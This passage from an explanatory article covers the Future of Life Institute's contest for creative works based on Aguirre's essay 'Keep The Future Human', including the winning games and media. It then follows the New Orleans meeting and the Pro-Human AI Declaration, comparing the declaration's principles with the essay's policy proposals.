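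Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the entries on the entrants' understanding of the essay's main ideas, the quality of the craft, and how easily a wide range of people could find and enjoy the work. The last criterion included the strength of an optional distribution plan, in which entrants could name a target audience, choose a channel and explain how they would spend $500 on promotion. Winners with especially good plans could receive a grant of $500 or more to carry them out.

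Entrants had to keep their work offline until judging ended. Winners would then publish in the 48 hours before FLI announced the results, and FLI could disqualify anyone who published sooner. The winning works would therefore all be new when FLI publicized them.

FLI also offered a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who persuaded another person to complete a sincere entry. Taylor, one of the organisers, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to spread the word, because the contest's impact depended on "getting it seen by the right people". Many readers of that forum already worry about AI, so the request was more likely to bring in entrants than to reach people new to the issue.

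Entrants had to rate their use of AI from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10, much as Aguirre had done in the essay.

On the contest page, FLI simplified the essay by equating AGI with "human-level AI", the definition Aguirre rejects. Entrants who relied on the page would have missed his own three-part definition.

### The prize money and the results

FLI offered five grand prizes of $10,000 each and ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 each, for a total of $100,000. The judges could add up to five special prizes of $2,500 each, which would raise the total to $112,500 before any distribution grants.

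The contest received more than 300 entries, according to *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), the newsletter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the results. The judges chose 24 winners, at most 8% of the entries. Nine of them received special prizes, four more than the rules had allowed for. If each of the nine got the advertised $2,500, the contest's prizes totaled $122,500, though FLI said only that the total was "over $100,000".

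The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had run a similar contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, the year before, in 2024. It offered six main prizes totaling $70,000 for educational material about the risks of superintelligence and received more than 180 entries. The later contest drew about two-thirds more entries, even though it was tied to a single long essay. The larger prize fund and the vouchers may have helped.

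### The winning works

Three of the five grand-prize works are games. Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi made *The AI After Tomorrow*, a print-at-home board game in which two players work together to find four "Solutions" for containing an AGI before six "Consequences" occur. The number of solutions matches Aguirre's four measures, though FLI does not say whether they are the same. In Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game*, the player is an "AI Policy Czar" who makes seven decisions on issues such as compute limits, liability and international cooperation. The decisions affect the risk from AGI and the public's trust, and lead to one of six endings. Nick Shapiro's *The Choice Before Us*, named after the essay's last chapter, puts the player in charge of an AI start-up.

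The other two winners describe the AGI race without asking the audience to play. Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* is a 3D animation that covers all four of Aguirre's measures and suggests what viewers can do. Vaibhav Jain's short story *The Button* is about a safety researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that the company will win the race. It deals with people inside the industry, who get less attention from Aguirre than governments do.

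Kraeva's game and the animation follow the essay's policy proposals most closely. A player or viewer would at least learn that Aguirre wants limits on computation and changes to liability, which the essay's early publicity mostly left out.

#### *The Choice Before Us*

The player runs a small AI laboratory that soon faces a rival. A player who builds too slowly loses resources to the rival, but building too fast without alignment causes a disaster in which everyone loses. Later the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If the framework passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. By then the world depends on the player's inventions in medicine, materials and climate technology, so there is still pressure to keep building.

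Shapiro built the essay's definition of AGI into the game. The player upgrades autonomy, generality and intelligence separately, and together these upgrades push the laboratory's systems towards AGI. One player commented that they enjoyed realising they had been unlocking "each of A, G, and I" as ways to level up. This is good evidence that players can grasp the definition without an explanation, though it comes from only one person, on a forum where people regularly discuss AI risk. Shapiro also kept the essay's idea of Tool AI, as the player wins by building limited systems that help people instead of replacing them.

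He greatly simplified the politics. He turned the essay's race among several companies and states into a contest with one rival, and its four measures into one framework that the player can accept or reject. The framework also works quickly, because the likely cheat gets caught. Aguirre's own plan needs chip controls and an international agreement to achieve the same result.

The game differs more seriously from the essay on alignment. In Shapiro's game, building AI quickly without aligning it causes disaster, so a player could reasonably conclude that building it quickly with alignment would be fine. A player could finish the game without encountering Aguirre's argument that solving alignment would not be enough.

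In *a browser game about ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nick Shapiro says that he made trade-offs to make the game fun and that it is not a simulation. He hoped readers would share it with friends and relatives who had heard of alignment but did not see why it mattered. One commenter thought newcomers might be confused and complained that the text appeared too slowly.

#### *Popping the AI barrier*

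One of the special prizes went to *Popping the AI barrier*, a series of four multi-slide Instagram posts. Its makers wanted to reach younger people, especially women, who learn by scrolling and seldom read long essays. They based the chapter titles on pop songs ("AI too well", for example, plays on Taylor Swift's "All Too Well") and arranged the chapters as a story so that readers would wait for the next post. The last slide has discussion questions for readers.

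The series follows the order of the essay's first half. It covers what people originally wanted from AI, then companies rushing into the field, then progress moving faster than ethics, and finally the risks of AGI. It keeps Aguirre's question about what AI is for, which fits his contrast between tools and replacements, but simplifies his account of competition into a story about ignored warnings.

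None of the four chapter descriptions mentions Tool AI, liability or limits on computation. A reader might finish them worried about AGI without knowing what Aguirre wants governments to do about it. The makers link to the essay and cite it in full, so the series can still serve as an introduction to it.

#### Who saw them

Neither FLI nor the makers of these two works published figures for views, players or downloads. FLI announced the winners in a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers, but that figure doesn't show how many people opened it or tried a game. The best available measure of the contest's effect is the number of entries, 300 or more, since each entrant was supposed to have read the essay.

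### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) next used the title for an invitation-only meeting on 26–28 January 2026. It put the meeting's page on the essay's subdomain and headed it "Keep The Future Human". The page included a draft of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, with a preamble by FLI.

About 90 people attended, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). She places the meeting in early January, but FLI's dates are more likely to be right because they appear on both the meeting page and the PDF of the declaration. Attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The guests included church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers. FLI's page has biographies of staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation, which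 rarely campaign on the same side.

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that companies' views tend to dominate such events because of the companies' size and money. FLI had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when leaders of AI companies signed the 23 principles from its conference at Asilomar in California.

Aguirre made the essay's argument at the meeting. According to an account by Marianna Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, he opened by praising AI as a tool for medicine, education and climate work. He then warned of a "race to replace" people and said that superintelligence would absorb power instead of distributing it. He asked the participants to agree on a declaration of principles by the end of the meeting.

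The discussions Richardson describes went well beyond the essay, covering chatbots that imitate intimacy, despair among young men, the role of churches, and a "digital feudalism" in which a few platforms control people's data. She headed her account "Keep the Future Human: Future of Life Institute" but did not mention the essay of the same name. She seems to have used the phrase to describe FLI's mission.

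### The declaration and the essay

FLI published the declaration, which has 33 principles under five headings, on 4 March 2026. According to FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the principles at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The meeting page has almost the same text, except that it repeats a principle about honest descriptions of AI's abilities. FLI may have updated the page afterwards, so the similarity does not prove that the participants made few changes.

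| Subject | Essay | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Blocked by a cap on computation until governments agree to lift it | Prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| AGI | Held back by liability and licensing | No mention |
| Computing power | Reports to a regulator and fixed caps | No mention |
| Company liability | Regardless of fault, for systems strong in all three properties | For defects, false claims about capabilities and poor safety controls |
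| Executives | Personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases | Criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children |
| Safety rules | Tiers based on the three properties | Independent standards; review before development if a highly autonomous system may be hard to control |
| Other countries | Talks leading to an international agreement | No mention |

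The two documents are most similar on superintelligence. Both call for stopping its development for now but leave open the possibility of building it later. However, the declaration's clause takes its wording, nearly unchanged, from a statement FLI organised in October 2025. That statement called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be developed "safely and controllably", as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported.

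Both documents also call for criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. The declaration is less specific on most other points. For example, its ban on superintelligence has no measurable threshold like Aguirre's caps.

The vagueness probably made agreement easier. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won approval from 94% of attendees. Unions, churches and conservative think tanks would probably not have agreed so readily on a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Many of the principles also concern things the essay's four measures do not cover, including children's attachment to chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, personal data and religious freedom.

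The idea of Tool AI remains only in the preamble, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praises "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". In the PDF version, only FLI signs the preamble, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. The PDF's two references are to a YouTube video and a blog post by Sam Altman called "The Merge", not to Aguirre's essay.

The Future of Life Institute counts 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories on the declaration's website and lists Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the best-known. Signing the declaration did not mean endorsing the essay. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration and told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, added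 its own statement calling for collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that FLI's work would slow innovation and give ground to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Aguirre tries to answer the point about China in the essay by proposing talks and export controls, but the declaration does not answer it.

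### From the essay's title to a movement's slogan

FLI used Aguirre's title for the meeting but "pro-human" for the declaration. *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, which announced the declaration to FLI's subscribers, does not mention the essay. Neither does the press release, in which Aguirre spoke of people "fighting for a human future".

The campaign group Ekō simplified the message further in its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, which has a goal of one million signatures. Ekō asks people to support the declaration's five headings and presents the cause mainly as a fight against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Altman. The petition does not mention superintelligence, although stopping it is the main goal of both the essay and the declaration.

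In February 2026 FLI also started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin says it was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The budget is about eighty times the contest's basic prize fund and partly addresses the For Humanity host's complaint that FLI spent too little on the public. But the campaign promotes AI regulation in general, not Aguirre's essay.
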